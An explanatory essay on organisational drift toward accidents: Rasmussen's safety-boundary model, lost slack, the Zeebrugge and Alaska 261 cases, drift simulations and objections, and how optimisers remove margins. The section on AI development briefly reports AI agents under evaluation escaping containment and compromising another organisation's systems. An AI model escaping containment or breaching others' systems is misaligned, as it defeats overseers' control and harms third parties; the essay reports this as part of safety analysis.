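# Efficiency pressure, lost slack and drift toward accidents in automated operations

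## Rasmussen's model of work near the safety boundary

An organisation under steady pressure to save money and effort tends to work closer and closer to the point where accidents happen, through steps that each seem reasonable to the people taking them. Jens Rasmussen modelled this movement in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), after several decades of research on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, later called the end point of this movement "drift into failure".

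Software now makes some of these savings. Businesses use optimisers, programs that search for the plan with the best score on a stated goal within stated limits, to set staff rotas, stock levels and the load on machines. When the goal is to cut costs, an empty hospital bed, a spare part on a shelf and a pilot on standby all worsen the score. Resources like these, beyond what normal work needs, are called slack.

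Lost slack connects automated optimisation to accidents only if optimisation removes slack and the loss of slack lets small disturbances become large ones. Either could be true without the other. A program might clear out stock that nobody would have missed, and a hospital might lose a reserve it badly needed through a budget cut that involved no software.

### Three boundaries and two gradients

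Accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. Rasmussen thought engineers could learn very little from this figure. People at work practically never follow written rules to the letter (civil servants can get the effect of a strike by working to rule), so after any accident an investigator can easily find somebody who broke one. Rasmussen wanted a model of the pressures that shape ordinary work, and he drew it as a space with three boundaries.

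Each position in the space is a possible way of doing the job, with a particular number of staff, speed and set of checks. The operating point is the organisation's current position. The space has three boundaries. The first is the boundary to economic failure, beyond which the organisation cannot cover its costs. The second is the boundary to unacceptable workload, beyond which the staff cannot or will not keep up. The third is the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance", or safety boundary, beyond which an accident can happen.

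Two steady pressures, which Rasmussen called gradients, act on the operating point. Management wants the work done more cheaply, which pushes the point away from economic failure. Workers look for easier ways to do the work, which pushes it away from overload. Both pressures also push the point partly toward the safety boundary, and in the basic model no pressure of similar strength pushes it back.

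The point moves irregularly because people vary how they work as conditions change from day to day, for example when a machine is down or a colleague is away. Rasmussen compared these local variations to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. People discover which shortcuts save effort by trying them. He wrote no equation for this, but the arithmetic of a random walk explains why a weak gradient is enough to move the point toward the safety boundary. Suppose that every change in working practice moves the point one unit toward or away from the boundary at random, plus a tenth of a unit toward it. Someone watching for a month would see noise, because the random part hides the steady part over a small number of changes. After 100 changes, the steady part has carried the point 10 units, about as far as the random part typically has. After 10,000 changes, the steady part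 amounts to 1,000 units and the random part to about 100.

Safety campaigns create a counter-gradient that pushes work back from the safety boundary. In Rasmussen's account, a campaign works only while it lasts, because the pressures to reduce cost and effort remain after it ends. He put more hope in making the boundary visible to the people who work near it.

The diagram has no scale, so it can't be used to measure how far a given railway or refinery is from an accident. The evidence is also one-sided, because Rasmussen found the migration in court reports on four disasters: the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the chemical plant explosion at Flixborough in England, the Chernobyl reactor and the ferry accident at Zeebrugge. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on a related theory, raises the general objection that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, while nobody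 examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Rasmussen's cases therefore make the mechanism believable but don't show how often organisations migrate toward the boundary and stop short of it.

### What the departments at Zeebrugge could not see

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that vehicles drove on and off, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The British government's page on the case, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193. The formal investigation had confirmed 188 deaths when it reported in September 1987.

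The open doors triggered the accident, but Rasmussen was more interested in the earlier decisions that had made the ship and its crew so vulnerable to a single lapse. He drew these decisions as a tree. One branch concerns stability. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies' routines produced excess loads, and passenger management let too many passengers aboard. The other branch concerns docking. Operations management transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to change its procedure. Under standing orders and time pressure from the same management, the crew fell into unsafe working patterns and rules of thumb.

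Each of these offices was trying to be cost-effective at its own job. A ship's stability margin is a kind of slack, and three parties used some of it without anyone tracking the total. Whether one more heavy lorry was safe depended on how many passengers were aboard and how much equipment the yard had fitted, which were other people's responsibility. An analyst can draw the whole tree fairly easily after the accident, but anyone working in a single department was very unlikely to see it beforehand.

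Rasmussen argued that the safety boundary for one person shifts with what others have done. A department can therefore move closer to an accident without changing its habits, which is a harder problem than carelessness.

Layered defences make this worse by hiding lapses. Designers of hazardous plants usually put several safeguards in a row, so that an accident requires all of them to fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. When one safeguard lapses and the others hold, nothing visible happens, so a skipped check saves ten minutes and does no apparent harm. Rasmussen expected the layers to degenerate systematically over time under pressure to be efficient.

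A clean record reveals little about how safe a plant is. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred, and one dangerous event a year that calls on them. With all three in place, the chance of an accident is one in a million per event. If two of them lapse, it rises to one in a hundred, ten thousand times higher. The plant would still have about a 90% chance of going the next decade without an accident, which would give its managers good reason to think things were going well.

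People who judge safety only by accidents won't see the decay, but a plant can detect it by testing each safeguard separately. Rasmussen noted that the risk calculations for nuclear plants assume somebody does this. Where nobody does, the accident is, in the phrase he took from investigators, waiting for its release. Removing the particular trigger then prevents the accident for a time, but another trigger is likely to occur.

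### Distance from the boundary and size of the moves

Organisations cannot see the safety boundary until somebody crosses it, so they work to a line of their own that lies short of it. Cook and Rasmussen (2005) called this line the marginal boundary in *Going solid*, an article on hospitals. The gap between the two boundaries is the organisation's margin for error. When people notice that they have crossed the marginal boundary, they call it a near miss and hurry back.

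The marginal boundary is a social convention, and it moves. A painful, well-publicised accident suddenly shifts it inwards. It creeps outwards during long quiet periods, as people cross it to save time or money and nothing happens. After enough repetitions, everyone normally works in the old danger zone. This creep uses up the margin while the organisation still sincerely believes that it respects its limits.

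The 2005 article also considers how far the operating point can jump, which the original diagram had left vague. Cook and Rasmussen compared a system far from the safety boundary that moves in small steps, one close to the boundary that also moves in small steps, and one that makes sudden large moves. The steady system near the boundary is riskier than the steady one far away, but it can last a long time because people keep its movements small. The erratic system can go from low risk to high risk in one move. In made-up units, operators of a system 10 units from the boundary that never moves more than 2 at a time would get several warnings before crossing it, while a system 30 units away that can jump 40 could cross without warning.

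This distinction matters for slack because removing slack could affect both quantities. When a hospital runs with fewer spare beds, its operating point moves nearer the limit. The next move may also be larger, since a surge that an empty ward would once have absorbed now affects the rest of the hospital. If only the distance to the limit changed, the hospital could compensate by being more careful, but larger moves are harder to handle with care alone.

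Cook and Rasmussen attribute the small moves of the operating point in organisations with good records to an accurate, shared understanding of where that point is, and name US commercial aviation and nuclear power as examples of such industries. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain one part of aviation differently. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately separated its parts. The sky is divided into sectors with controlled handovers, and aircraft are kept far enough apart for a controller's mistake to be corrected before it matters. The distance between planes is slack, and on their account the system's steadiness depends on it and better awareness would not replace it. Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications for anyone who wants to reduce that distance.

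Surfing Complexity's blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* compares Rasmussen's model with that of David Woods, a safety researcher whose work also centres on boundaries. According to the post, the pressure for "faster, better, cheaper" pushes the operating point toward the safety boundary in Rasmussen's model, whereas in Woods's it makes the system brittle at the boundary. Lost slack fits Woods's model at least as well as Rasmussen's.

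In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen were confident that modern management techniques and information systems had removed inefficiencies from hospitals and, as a side effect, removed the buffers that used to absorb surges in demand. They supported this claim with cases from practice but did not measure the effect. They also noted that few research results existed on how operating points move.

### Kinds of slack, and what coupling adds

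Slack takes several forms, most of which any household has. A usually empty guest bedroom is spare capacity, and a second packet of coffee in the cupboard is stock. Leaving for the station twenty minutes early gives slack in time. A spare key at a neighbour's house is a backup. A grandparent who can fetch a child from school when a parent's train is late provides slack in people. Savings are also slack, since they can buy most of the other forms, though often not quickly.

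A buffer is slack placed between two steps so that trouble in one does not immediately reach the other, as a full freezer lets a household cook dinner when the shop is closed. Redundancy is slack in the form of a second means of doing the same job, kept in case the first fails, such as the neighbour's key. Utilisation is the share of capacity in use, so it falls as slack rises. A ward with 19 of its 20 beds occupied has a utilisation of 95%.

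The amount of slack "beyond what normal work needs" depends on the baseline. Marczyk, Saurin and colleagues (2023), in *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units*, studied a large private hospital in Brazil during the COVID-19 pandemic and identified 27 instances of slack in its space, electricity, oxygen and air treatment. Where they could, they measured slack as the amount above the legal minimum. A patient room of 19 square metres has 90% slack against the Brazilian minimum of about 10 square metres, but only about 6% against the American minimum they cite, which is 18. Whoever sets an optimiser's baseline therefore largely decides how much of the room it treats as waste.

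Some slack is waste. Marczyk and colleagues mention a hospital ward that needed two automated medicine cabinets only because demand peaked at certain hours. Once staff evened out the demand, one cabinet was enough. Extra safeguards can also make workers complacent, and extra parts can interfere with the rest of the system. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues use the case to argue that redundancy is among the least effective ways to make a design safe.

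Kinds of slack also differ in what they protect against. In *Cut them some slack*, van de Baan, Hameleers and colleagues (2026) analysed 342 yearly records from Dutch hospitals between 2017 and 2021. Staff absence rose less during the pandemic in hospitals with larger financial reserves or more capacity to borrow. They report no such protection from higher staffing levels, and staff turnover was higher at both the lowest and highest staffing levels than in the middle. This is decent evidence that some slack absorbs a shock, but absence and turnover are very different from accidents, so the finding is not evidence about safety.

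Lost slack leads to a large failure only if trouble can spread from one part of a system to another. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term tight coupling for systems in which a change in one part quickly forces changes in others. In such a system, work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. A university, his example of loose coupling, can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

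*Accidents, Normal* lists "little slack possible in supplies, equipment, personnel" as a characteristic of tight coupling. Removing slack therefore tightens coupling more or less by definition, and evidence that it does so adds little. Using this idea to explain accidents also requires the claim that disturbances spread further and do more damage in tightly coupled systems, which could turn out to be false.

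Perrow's theory also differs from Rasmussen's on the role of pressure. According to the entry, the purest kind of system accident happens without production pressure, when small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, even though nobody did anything seriously wrong. A system can therefore be dangerous without having drifted, because its designers made it tightly coupled. Pressure increases the number of small failures that can interact. Drift might also turn a loosely coupled system into a tightly coupled one after the design is finished.

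### Accidents and service collapses

Rasmussen was writing about the loss of control over physical processes that can injure people or damage property, so an accident in this sense involves injury or damage. Several of the best-documented recent failures are service collapses, which are large-scale losses of a service, such as a power cut across a region or an airline that stops flying for days. The literature has long discussed both. Cook and Rasmussen used the large power outages in the United States and Britain as a convenient example of tightly coupled failure, and Rasmussen's own example of trouble spreading through linked computers was the Wall Street turbulence of 1987.

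Keeping a service running can even conflict with preventing accidents. A chemical plant's safety system works by shutting the plant down. Shutdowns cost money, so operators take great care to avoid needless ones, but when a shutdown is warranted, the loss of service prevents the accident. Similarly, an airline that cancels flights strands its passengers but doesn't injure them. Evidence that thin reserves lead to service collapses is therefore good evidence about how trouble spreads, but weaker evidence about deaths.

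The number of deaths also depends on conditions that have little to do with slack inside the organisation, such as the weather, the time of day and the distance to the nearest houses. At Bhopal, between 4,000 and 10,000 people died. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but none became another Bhopal, because the other conditions present there were absent.

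Sometimes, though, the service keeps people alive, and its collapse quickly becomes an accident. Marczyk and colleagues report that Brazilian rules require a hospital's mechanical ventilators to restart automatically on emergency power within 15 seconds of a serious drop in voltage, and the emergency supply to last at least 24 hours.

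## How drift proceeds and whether it can be tested

Rasmussen's diagram shows the direction in which an organisation tends to move, but it doesn't explain why competent people, with a regulator watching, would let it keep moving that way for decades. Dekker offered an explanation in *Why we need new accident models*, a 2004 paper on aviation, and expanded it into a book in 2011.

In Dekker's account, scarcity and competition drive the drift, because an airline has to stay in business as well as stay safe. The steps are small, and people judge each one against the step before it rather than against the original standard. The book gives more weight to early conditions, because a design choice made before the first flight can decide how much a relaxed rule will matter decades later. It also stresses "unruly technology", which behaves differently in service from what its designers predicted,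 so nobody knows quite where the safe limit lies. The bodies meant to protect the public contribute to the drift too, because each small relaxation that a regulator or committee approves becomes the standard from which the next one starts.

### The jackscrew on Alaska Airlines flight 261

Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000. All 88 people on board died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident summary, *Anacapa Island, California* (2002).

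The aircraft on flight 261 belonged to the MD-80 family, which descends from the Douglas DC-9 of 1965. In these planes, the angle of the horizontal tail is set by a nut that moves up and down a vertical screw called the jackscrew. The threads carry a load of about 5,000 pounds in flight and wear away without grease. On flight 261 the nut's threads wore out and gave way, the tail swung far out of its normal range, and the pilots could no longer control the pitch. The earlier DC-8 had two jackscrews, but the DC-9 and its successors had only one, with a tube running through it as a backup. The tube also broke on flight 261.

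Douglas originally recommended greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours, which could mean taking a plane out of service every few weeks. Within a year, airlines were reporting much more wear than Douglas had predicted. The company responded by recommending an "end-play check" every 3,600 hours, in which a mechanic measures how loosely the nut sits on the screw. Dekker traces what Alaska did with both intervals from 1985:

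| Year | Hours between greasings | Hours between end-play checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

The 1987 greasing interval is in doubt. BTW Media, drawing on the NTSB's final report, gives it as about 500 hours. If that is right, Alaska Airlines shortened the interval once before doubling it the following year. Both accounts agree on the final figures.

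Several of these changes were side effects of changes to a routine inspection schedule. From 1988 Alaska greased the jackscrew at every eighth routine inspection, or "A check". When the airline stretched the time between A checks from 125 flight hours to 150 and then 200, the greasing interval rose from 1,000 hours to 1,200 and then 1,600. In 1996 the airline moved the job to a separate task card that called for greasing every eight months, with no limit in flight hours. The number of flight hours between greasings then depended on how much Alaska flew its planes. Flying them 10% more would have added about 255 hours without any change to the maintenance rules. The 1996 change was also the largest in the table, an increase of nearly 60%, so the steps in this case were not all tiny.

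Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines kept revising the guidance behind these schedules, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the longer intervals. Nobody required mechanics to record the end-play they measured, and the manufacturer showed no interest in the numbers, so the wear could increase for years without anyone seeing a trend.

In 1997, mechanics in Oakland checked the nut on the aircraft that later crashed and measured its play at exactly 0.040 inch, the maximum allowed. The rules did not make clear whether a nut at the limit had to be replaced, and Oakland had no replacement parts in stock. Six days and several shift changes later, after another check gave a better reading, the plane went back into service with the old parts. Having a spare in stock would have made replacement cheaper and quicker, but nobody can know whether it would have changed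 the decision.

FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* gives the probable cause of the accident as excessive wear of the nut from insufficient lubrication, with the extended greasing interval and the FAA's approval of it as a contributing factor. It adds that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. The time between a lapse and its consequences was slack in which mechanics could correct a missed or botched greasing, and the airline had used most of it by greasing less often. One failed greasing leaves the screw without fresh grease for 1,400 hours at 700-hour intervals, and for 5,100 hours at 2,550-hour intervals. Dekker reports that the recovered jackscrew may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease.

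### Why a clean record misleads

An airline that lengthens its greasing interval can count the savings immediately, but the reduction in safety may take years to appear. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, attributes the apparent conflict between performance and safety to this difference in timing. Organisations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly, over the long term. In the meantime, each safe landing seems to confirm that the most recent saving did no harm.

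A run of operations without an accident is very weak evidence that relaxed practices are safe. If each operation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in an accident, the chance of completing 500 in a row without one is about 95% (0.9999^500). If relaxed practices raise the risk tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, that chance is still about 61% (0.999^500). A manager who initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely should be only about 61% confident of the lower one after 500 operations without an accident.

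Ruling out an accident risk of 1 in 1,000 per operation with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 accident-free operations under the same working practices, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. An organisation that relaxes a rule every few hundred operations has to restart the count each time, but its managers will probably continue to cite the whole record.

The marginal boundary is the limit an organisation sets for itself short of the real one, and periods with few accidents move it closer to the real limit. In *Going Solid and Flirting With the Margin*, Cook (2015) told the heads of Europe's air traffic control providers that "low accident frequency encourages flirting with the margin".

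The creep also distorts the count of near misses, so an airline's reported incidents could fall while its risk rises. Dekker points out that before 1985, skipping an end-play check at 2,500 hours could have counted as an incident at Alaska. By 1996 the approved interval was almost four times as long, so there was nothing to report. Mechanics often greased the jackscrew at night from the basket of a lift truck, working by feel through two small access panels. One had started wearing a head lamp. They didn't report any of this because it was how they always did the job.

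The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a similar process in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called it the normalisation of deviance: a practice that violates a safety norm comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Engineers had openly documented erosion of the O-ring seals in the shuttle's boosters, and NASA took each safe return as a sign that the erosion was tolerable. The night before the launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in freezing weather. By then, those urging caution had to prove a launch unsafe, whereas earlier those who wanted to fly had to prove it safe. Vaughan thought the managers sincerely believed the shuttle would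 be fine and had not knowingly gambled with lives.

NASA's engineers had measured the erosion and argued about it, whereas Alaska had no running record of wear. By Dekker's account, Alaska broke no rule when it extended its intervals, because the rule changed along with the practice. Giving worried engineers more authority might have stopped the Challenger launch, but an airline in Alaska's position first needed measurements of the wear.

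### Drift in simulations

If a few feedback loops are enough to cause drift, a computer model containing only those loops should drift too. Morrison and Wears built such a model of Rasmussen's theory in 2021. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes its structure before adapting it to shipping. Morrison and Wears reduced Rasmussen's space to a single vertical scale, with greater safety at the top, and merged the limits on cost and workload into one efficiency boundary. Safety pressure pushes the operating point up, more strongly as it approaches the marginal boundary, while efficiency pressure pushes it down. With only these two loops, the operating point would settle where the pressures balance.

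Two further loops upset the balance. In the first, day-to-day variation sometimes carries the operating point past the marginal boundary. If no accident follows, the organisation accepts the new position and lowers the boundary. Safety pressure then weakens, the operating point sinks, and the next excursion starts from lower down. In the second, the efficiency boundary moves in the same way. After a spell of cheaper work without an accident, managers come to expect that level of efficiency and press for more. An accident happens when an excursion crosses the safety boundary, which has not moved. A near miss briefly raises safety pressure, which restrains the movement, but it also lowers the marginal boundary. The simulated organisation behaved much as Rasmussen had described.

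Nizar and colleagues treated workload separately and ran two scenarios 100 times each, varying whether managers on shore knew how far crews at sea had stretched their procedures and took it into account. Over 15 simulated years, companies with uninformed managers averaged 13.1 accidents, compared with 7.8 for those with informed managers. The uninformed companies also grew more dangerous with time, averaging 0.40 accidents in the one-year runs but 0.87 a year in the 15-year runs.

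Another simulation, documented in the supplement to *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap*, includes the regulator and treats slack explicitly. Engineers learn to prevent the common failures of a new technology, so failures become rarer and the risk seems smaller. The regulator comes to trust the operator, and becomes more willing to relax tolerance limits and maintenance requirements that exist to absorb unforeseen trouble. The model treats these as a buffer called disaster prevention capacity, C. It compares C with L, the likelihood of a disastrous event, and calculates the size of a disaster D as

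D = max(0, L − C) × k

where k is a constant that sets the impact. Nothing happens while C exceeds L. In made-up numbers, if L rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while C falls from 0.50 to 0.35, the system goes from no disaster to a disaster, although L alone would not have reached the old level of C. A shrinking buffer can therefore contribute as much as a growing hazard, and in this model the shrinkage begins with something good, the successful prevention of small failures. Whistleblowers slow the process by raising the perceived risk.

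These simulations show that such loops can produce drift, but not that the loops exist in real organisations at the assumed strength. The quantities in the shipping model have no physical units, and its builders checked only that it was soundly constructed and how it behaved in extreme scenarios. The confidence-trap model has 43 parameters, and one of its equations makes safety erode whenever productivity is below its target. Because the drift is built into the model, its appearance in the output is not evidence that airlines or chemical plants drift.

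### Objections to drift

Every organisation changes its practices over the years, so an investigator who knows the outcome can usually find a series of changes that leads to it. Supporters of Perrow's theory thought that accounts of gradual migration were useful only in hindsight, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). Snook, another researcher, investigated accidents with this criticism in mind and arrived at a version called "practical drift", in which the parts of an organisation gradually become decoupled and the danger comes when a sudden change forces them to work closely together again. Because this kind of drift loosens coupling for a long time before the accident, evidence of drift alone does not show that an organisation lost slack or became more tightly coupled.

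A more serious problem is that accounts of drift select cases that ended in accidents. Three weeks after the Alaska crash, reporters surveyed the airlines that flew the same family of aircraft. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) gives greasing intervals of 900 flight hours at American, 1,000 at Hawaiian and 2,500 at US Airways, the same as the newspaper's figure for Alaska. Airborne Express greased or checked the assembly every 500 hours. The FAA had approved all of these intervals. US Airways had moved as far from the original recommendation as Alaska had, but no textbook on drift discusses it, because its jackscrews did not fail.

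Maintenance lapses that did not lead to a crash continued at Alaska as well. According to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002), mechanics there had recently failed twice to lubricate a rudder component properly and twice botched wear checks on jackscrews. NTSB staff wanted another inspection of the airline, but the proposal failed, mainly because board member John Goglia objected to putting so much attention on Alaska while the industry was in financial trouble and two carriers were in bankruptcy. The episode supports Dekker's claim that scarcity also affects the bodies that protect safety.

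A made-up example shows roughly how many cases might be missing from accident reports. In it, 100 organisations each start with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per operation, and that risk doubles after every 500 operations without an accident. After 2,000 operations, about 47 would have had no accident, even though their risk had risen eightfold. Investigators would write reports on the other 53. About five of those would have had their accident in the first 500 operations, before any drift. The investigators would find drift in the remaining 48 or so, and could easily conclude that drift always ends in an accident.

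Dekker's wording makes the idea even harder to test. He writes that all open systems are "continually adrift inside their safety envelopes". Stated this broadly, the theory counts an organisation as drifting whether or not it has an accident, so no particular organisation could prove it wrong.

*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) calls drift "a mystifying construct". It argues that explanations by drift assume there was one rational, optimal way to do the work and that operators or managers violated it. It also objects that they ignore engineering design, workers' participation and the economic reasons for optimisation. The economic objection does not apply to Dekker, who explains drift mainly by scarcity and competition. He also insists that the people involved were doing normal work within the rules. The objection about design is stronger. The NTSB listed the MD-80's lack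 of a fail-safe mechanism among the contributing causes of the crash, and a plane that could survive the loss of one nut would have depended less heavily on maintenance schedules. The objection to assuming an optimal baseline also has some force, because nobody knew enough to call every extension beyond 350 hours a step toward disaster. The original interval of 300 to 350 hours was an early recommendation for a technology whose wear Douglas had misjudged, and several airlines operated at two or three times that interval.

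### What a forward-looking test would measure

Defenders of the idea reply that people can observe drift as it happens. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that migration toward higher risk is predictable, and that organisations can prevent it by design or detect it with leading indicators, which are measurements that change before accidents do. *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* describes finding good indicators as a continuing challenge, partly because the routes to an accident in a complex system are hard to understand in advance.

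One promising method uses the safety case, a written argument made before a system enters service that it is safe enough under stated conditions. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers an automated system on an airport runway. To get more aircraft through in good weather, the operators might allow a larger error in the aircraft's track, or let the automatic controller disengage later. The safety case recorded the original limits as claims, so anyone can measure how often and how far operations depart from them without waiting for an accident. This answers much of the objection that drift is identified only in hindsight, provided that the original document is kept. If the operator rewrites it to match current practice, the measurements no longer show the drift, as happened at Alaska.

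A proper test would follow many organisations, starting before anyone knew which would have accidents. Researchers would record each organisation's working limits at the start as a fixed baseline. They would then measure the pressure on each organisation from budgets, competition or staffing, and the physical state of its safeguards. The results could contradict any of the theory's three predictions: that organisations under more pressure move further from their baselines, that most of the movement is toward danger, and that the organisations that move furthest later have more failures.

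Accidents alone would be a poor outcome measure for a single organisation but a useful one for large groups. With the risks from the earlier calculation, about 39 of 100 drifted organisations would have at least one accident in 500 operations, compared with about 5 of 100 steady ones. Few industries have 200 comparable organisations, but a study that measured physical wear would need far fewer. The airlines in the newspaper's survey greased the same kind of jackscrew at intervals from 500 to 2,500 hours, and end-play checks measure wear in thousandths of an inch. If the airlines had kept those readings, a researcher could have tested before 2000 whether jackscrews greased less often wore faster.

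The assumption about pressure also needs testing, because more pressure may not always reduce safety. In a 2026 survey of firms, *When technology awakens willingness but stalls action*, moderate performance pressure was associated with better safety behaviour and high pressure with worse. On a five-point scale, the estimated turning point was 3.47 when the safety effort worked through the firm's institutions and 3.86 when it worked through its technology. The average firm was below both. These are associations between survey answers, so they can't show change over time, but they are evidence against the rule that more pressure always means less safety.

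People outside the organisation may notice changes that insiders have stopped seeing. Patients, for example, have not had years to get used to a ward's shortcuts, and *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* proposes using their reports to detect drift in hospitals.

Software operations produce plenty of data that is easy to misread. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) points out that many useful signals are shares of a whole, such as the division of engineers' effort among tasks. Suppose a team spends 60% of its time on new features, 30% on repairs and 10% on testing. Moving five points from features to repairs changes little, while moving five points from testing to repairs halves the testing, but a monitor that measures ordinary distance treats the two shifts as equal. Software also changes so often that a monitoring scheme can go out of date before the rare event it was meant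 to predict.

### Drift in AI development

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced AI models are predisposed to drift toward failure. They take four conditions from the Challenger shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, safety information that fails to reach decision-makers, and regulators who grow too close to the industry. On the 737 MAX, Boeing gradually expanded the authority of a minor piece of flight-control software, let it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable at the time.

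Some of Barkett and colleagues' evidence about AI is well documented. Safety researchers have publicly left AI companies, saying that products took priority over safety. The companies define, conduct and enforce many of their own safety evaluations. In August 2026, OpenAI published an account of a July incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another organisation's systems. The incident establishes that the containment failed, but establishing drift would also require a record of people loosening the containment step by step because earlier tests had gone well. The paper presents no such record, so its claim that AI companies are where NASA was before 1986 remains an analogy. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun" and that the same departures and policy changes would fit organisations that were learning under difficult conditions.

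Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw wider lessons from past disasters for assessing AI. In one documented case of harm they cite, a model that allocated extra medical care used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. This was a serious failure of risk perception, but it came from the initial choice of measure rather than from gradual drift. Kroll and colleagues also hold that organisations knew about the hazards behind major industrial disasters beforehand and failed to act on them, whereas Dekker thinks insiders often do not see the drift at all. If Kroll and colleagues are right about AI companies, better measurement will help less than giving somebody the power to stop a release.

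Barkett and colleagues propose a test. AI companies publish their safety policies and revise them, so a researcher can date each revision and code whether it loosened or tightened the rules. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but follow competitive events and become more permissive over time if companies are normalising deviance. The test could therefore count against the drift explanation, which most accounts of drift don't allow. Its weak point is timing. If rivals release an important model every two weeks and the researcher counts any revision within 14 days of a release as a response to competition, every revision will qualify. The researcher would have to set the window in advance and compare the result with what chance would produce. Policy text may also stay the same while practice changes, so figures such as the hours of safety testing before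 each release would be a closer equivalent of Alaska's greasing intervals.

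## How optimising software finds and removes slack

Alaska Airlines stretched its greasing interval over eleven years, and people had to propose and approve each step. An optimiser can search for savings every few minutes, including those people would find too small or tedious to pursue. Its tendency to use up slack follows from simple mathematics.

### Why the best plan sits on a limit

Suppose a haulier earns money on every tonne a lorry carries, and the lorry can safely carry 20 tonnes. Adding weight to any load below 20 tonnes would earn more, so an optimiser sets the load at 20. Mathematicians say that the limit "binds". Whenever more output or less cost is always better, the best plan reaches at least one limit, because otherwise a small change would improve it.

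An optimiser leaves slack under one limit when it reaches another limit first. If the haulier runs out of drivers before it runs out of lorries, some lorries stay in the yard. But a spare lorry costs money, so a second optimiser that sets the size of the fleet will remove it. When no other limit stops it first, an optimiser stays below a limit only if its goal includes a cost that rises as it nears that limit. If heavy loads wear out tyres fast enough and the goal includes the cost of tyres, the best load might be 17 tonnes, which is below the maximum.

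In practice the limit is usually an estimate. Suppose the haulier's engineers estimate it at 20 tonnes, with an error that is equally likely to be high or low and has a standard deviation of one tonne. A load of exactly 20 tonnes then has a 50% chance of exceeding the true limit. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance is 16% for a load of 19 tonnes and about 2% for a load of 18. A plan that runs exactly at ten such estimated limits, with independent errors, has about a one in a thousand chance of staying within all the true ones.

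Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Linear Optimization* gives an example in which the margin pays for itself. A drug company can extract an active ingredient from either of two raw materials, at $9,995 a gram from one and $10,000 a gram from the other. The optimiser's plan uses only the cheaper material, in exactly the amount needed for 17,552 packs, and has a predicted profit of $8,820. However, the ingredient content of the cheaper material varies by plus or minus 2%. Half the time the company falls short, and a 2% loss of output cuts the profit by about a fifth. The plan's average profit is a little under $7,900.

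The ingredient content of the more expensive material varies by only 0.5%. A plan that allows for the worst case in both materials buys the more expensive one and guarantees a profit of about $8,295. Its predicted profit is 6% lower than the original plan's, but it earns about 5% more on average. The original plan chose the more variable material because it made the ingredient 0.05% cheaper.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also report a study of 94 standard test problems. In 13 of them, errors of 0.01% in the uncertain data could make the best plan break a limit by 50% or more. Plans that allowed for errors of 0.1% were less than 1% worse on the measure being optimised. An optimiser can therefore keep a margin, but only if someone specifies how large the errors in its data might be.

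### The optimiser's curse

The plan that looks best of many is often one whose estimates happened to err in its favour, so it tends to turn out worse than expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, which the reference page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all really worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of one, but the highest of the three is too high by an average of 0.85.

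A program that picks the machine with the most estimated room tends to overestimate the room on that machine. Suppose a scheduling program sends a large job to whichever of three machines seems to have the most room, when all three have the same amount. It will have overestimated the room on the chosen machine seven times out of eight. The average overestimate grows with the number of machines, from about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of 10 to 2.5 for the best of 100. If the estimates are typically off by 5%, the best of 100 machines looks about 12.5% roomier than it is. A faster computer that compares more plans makes this worse unless the estimates also improve.

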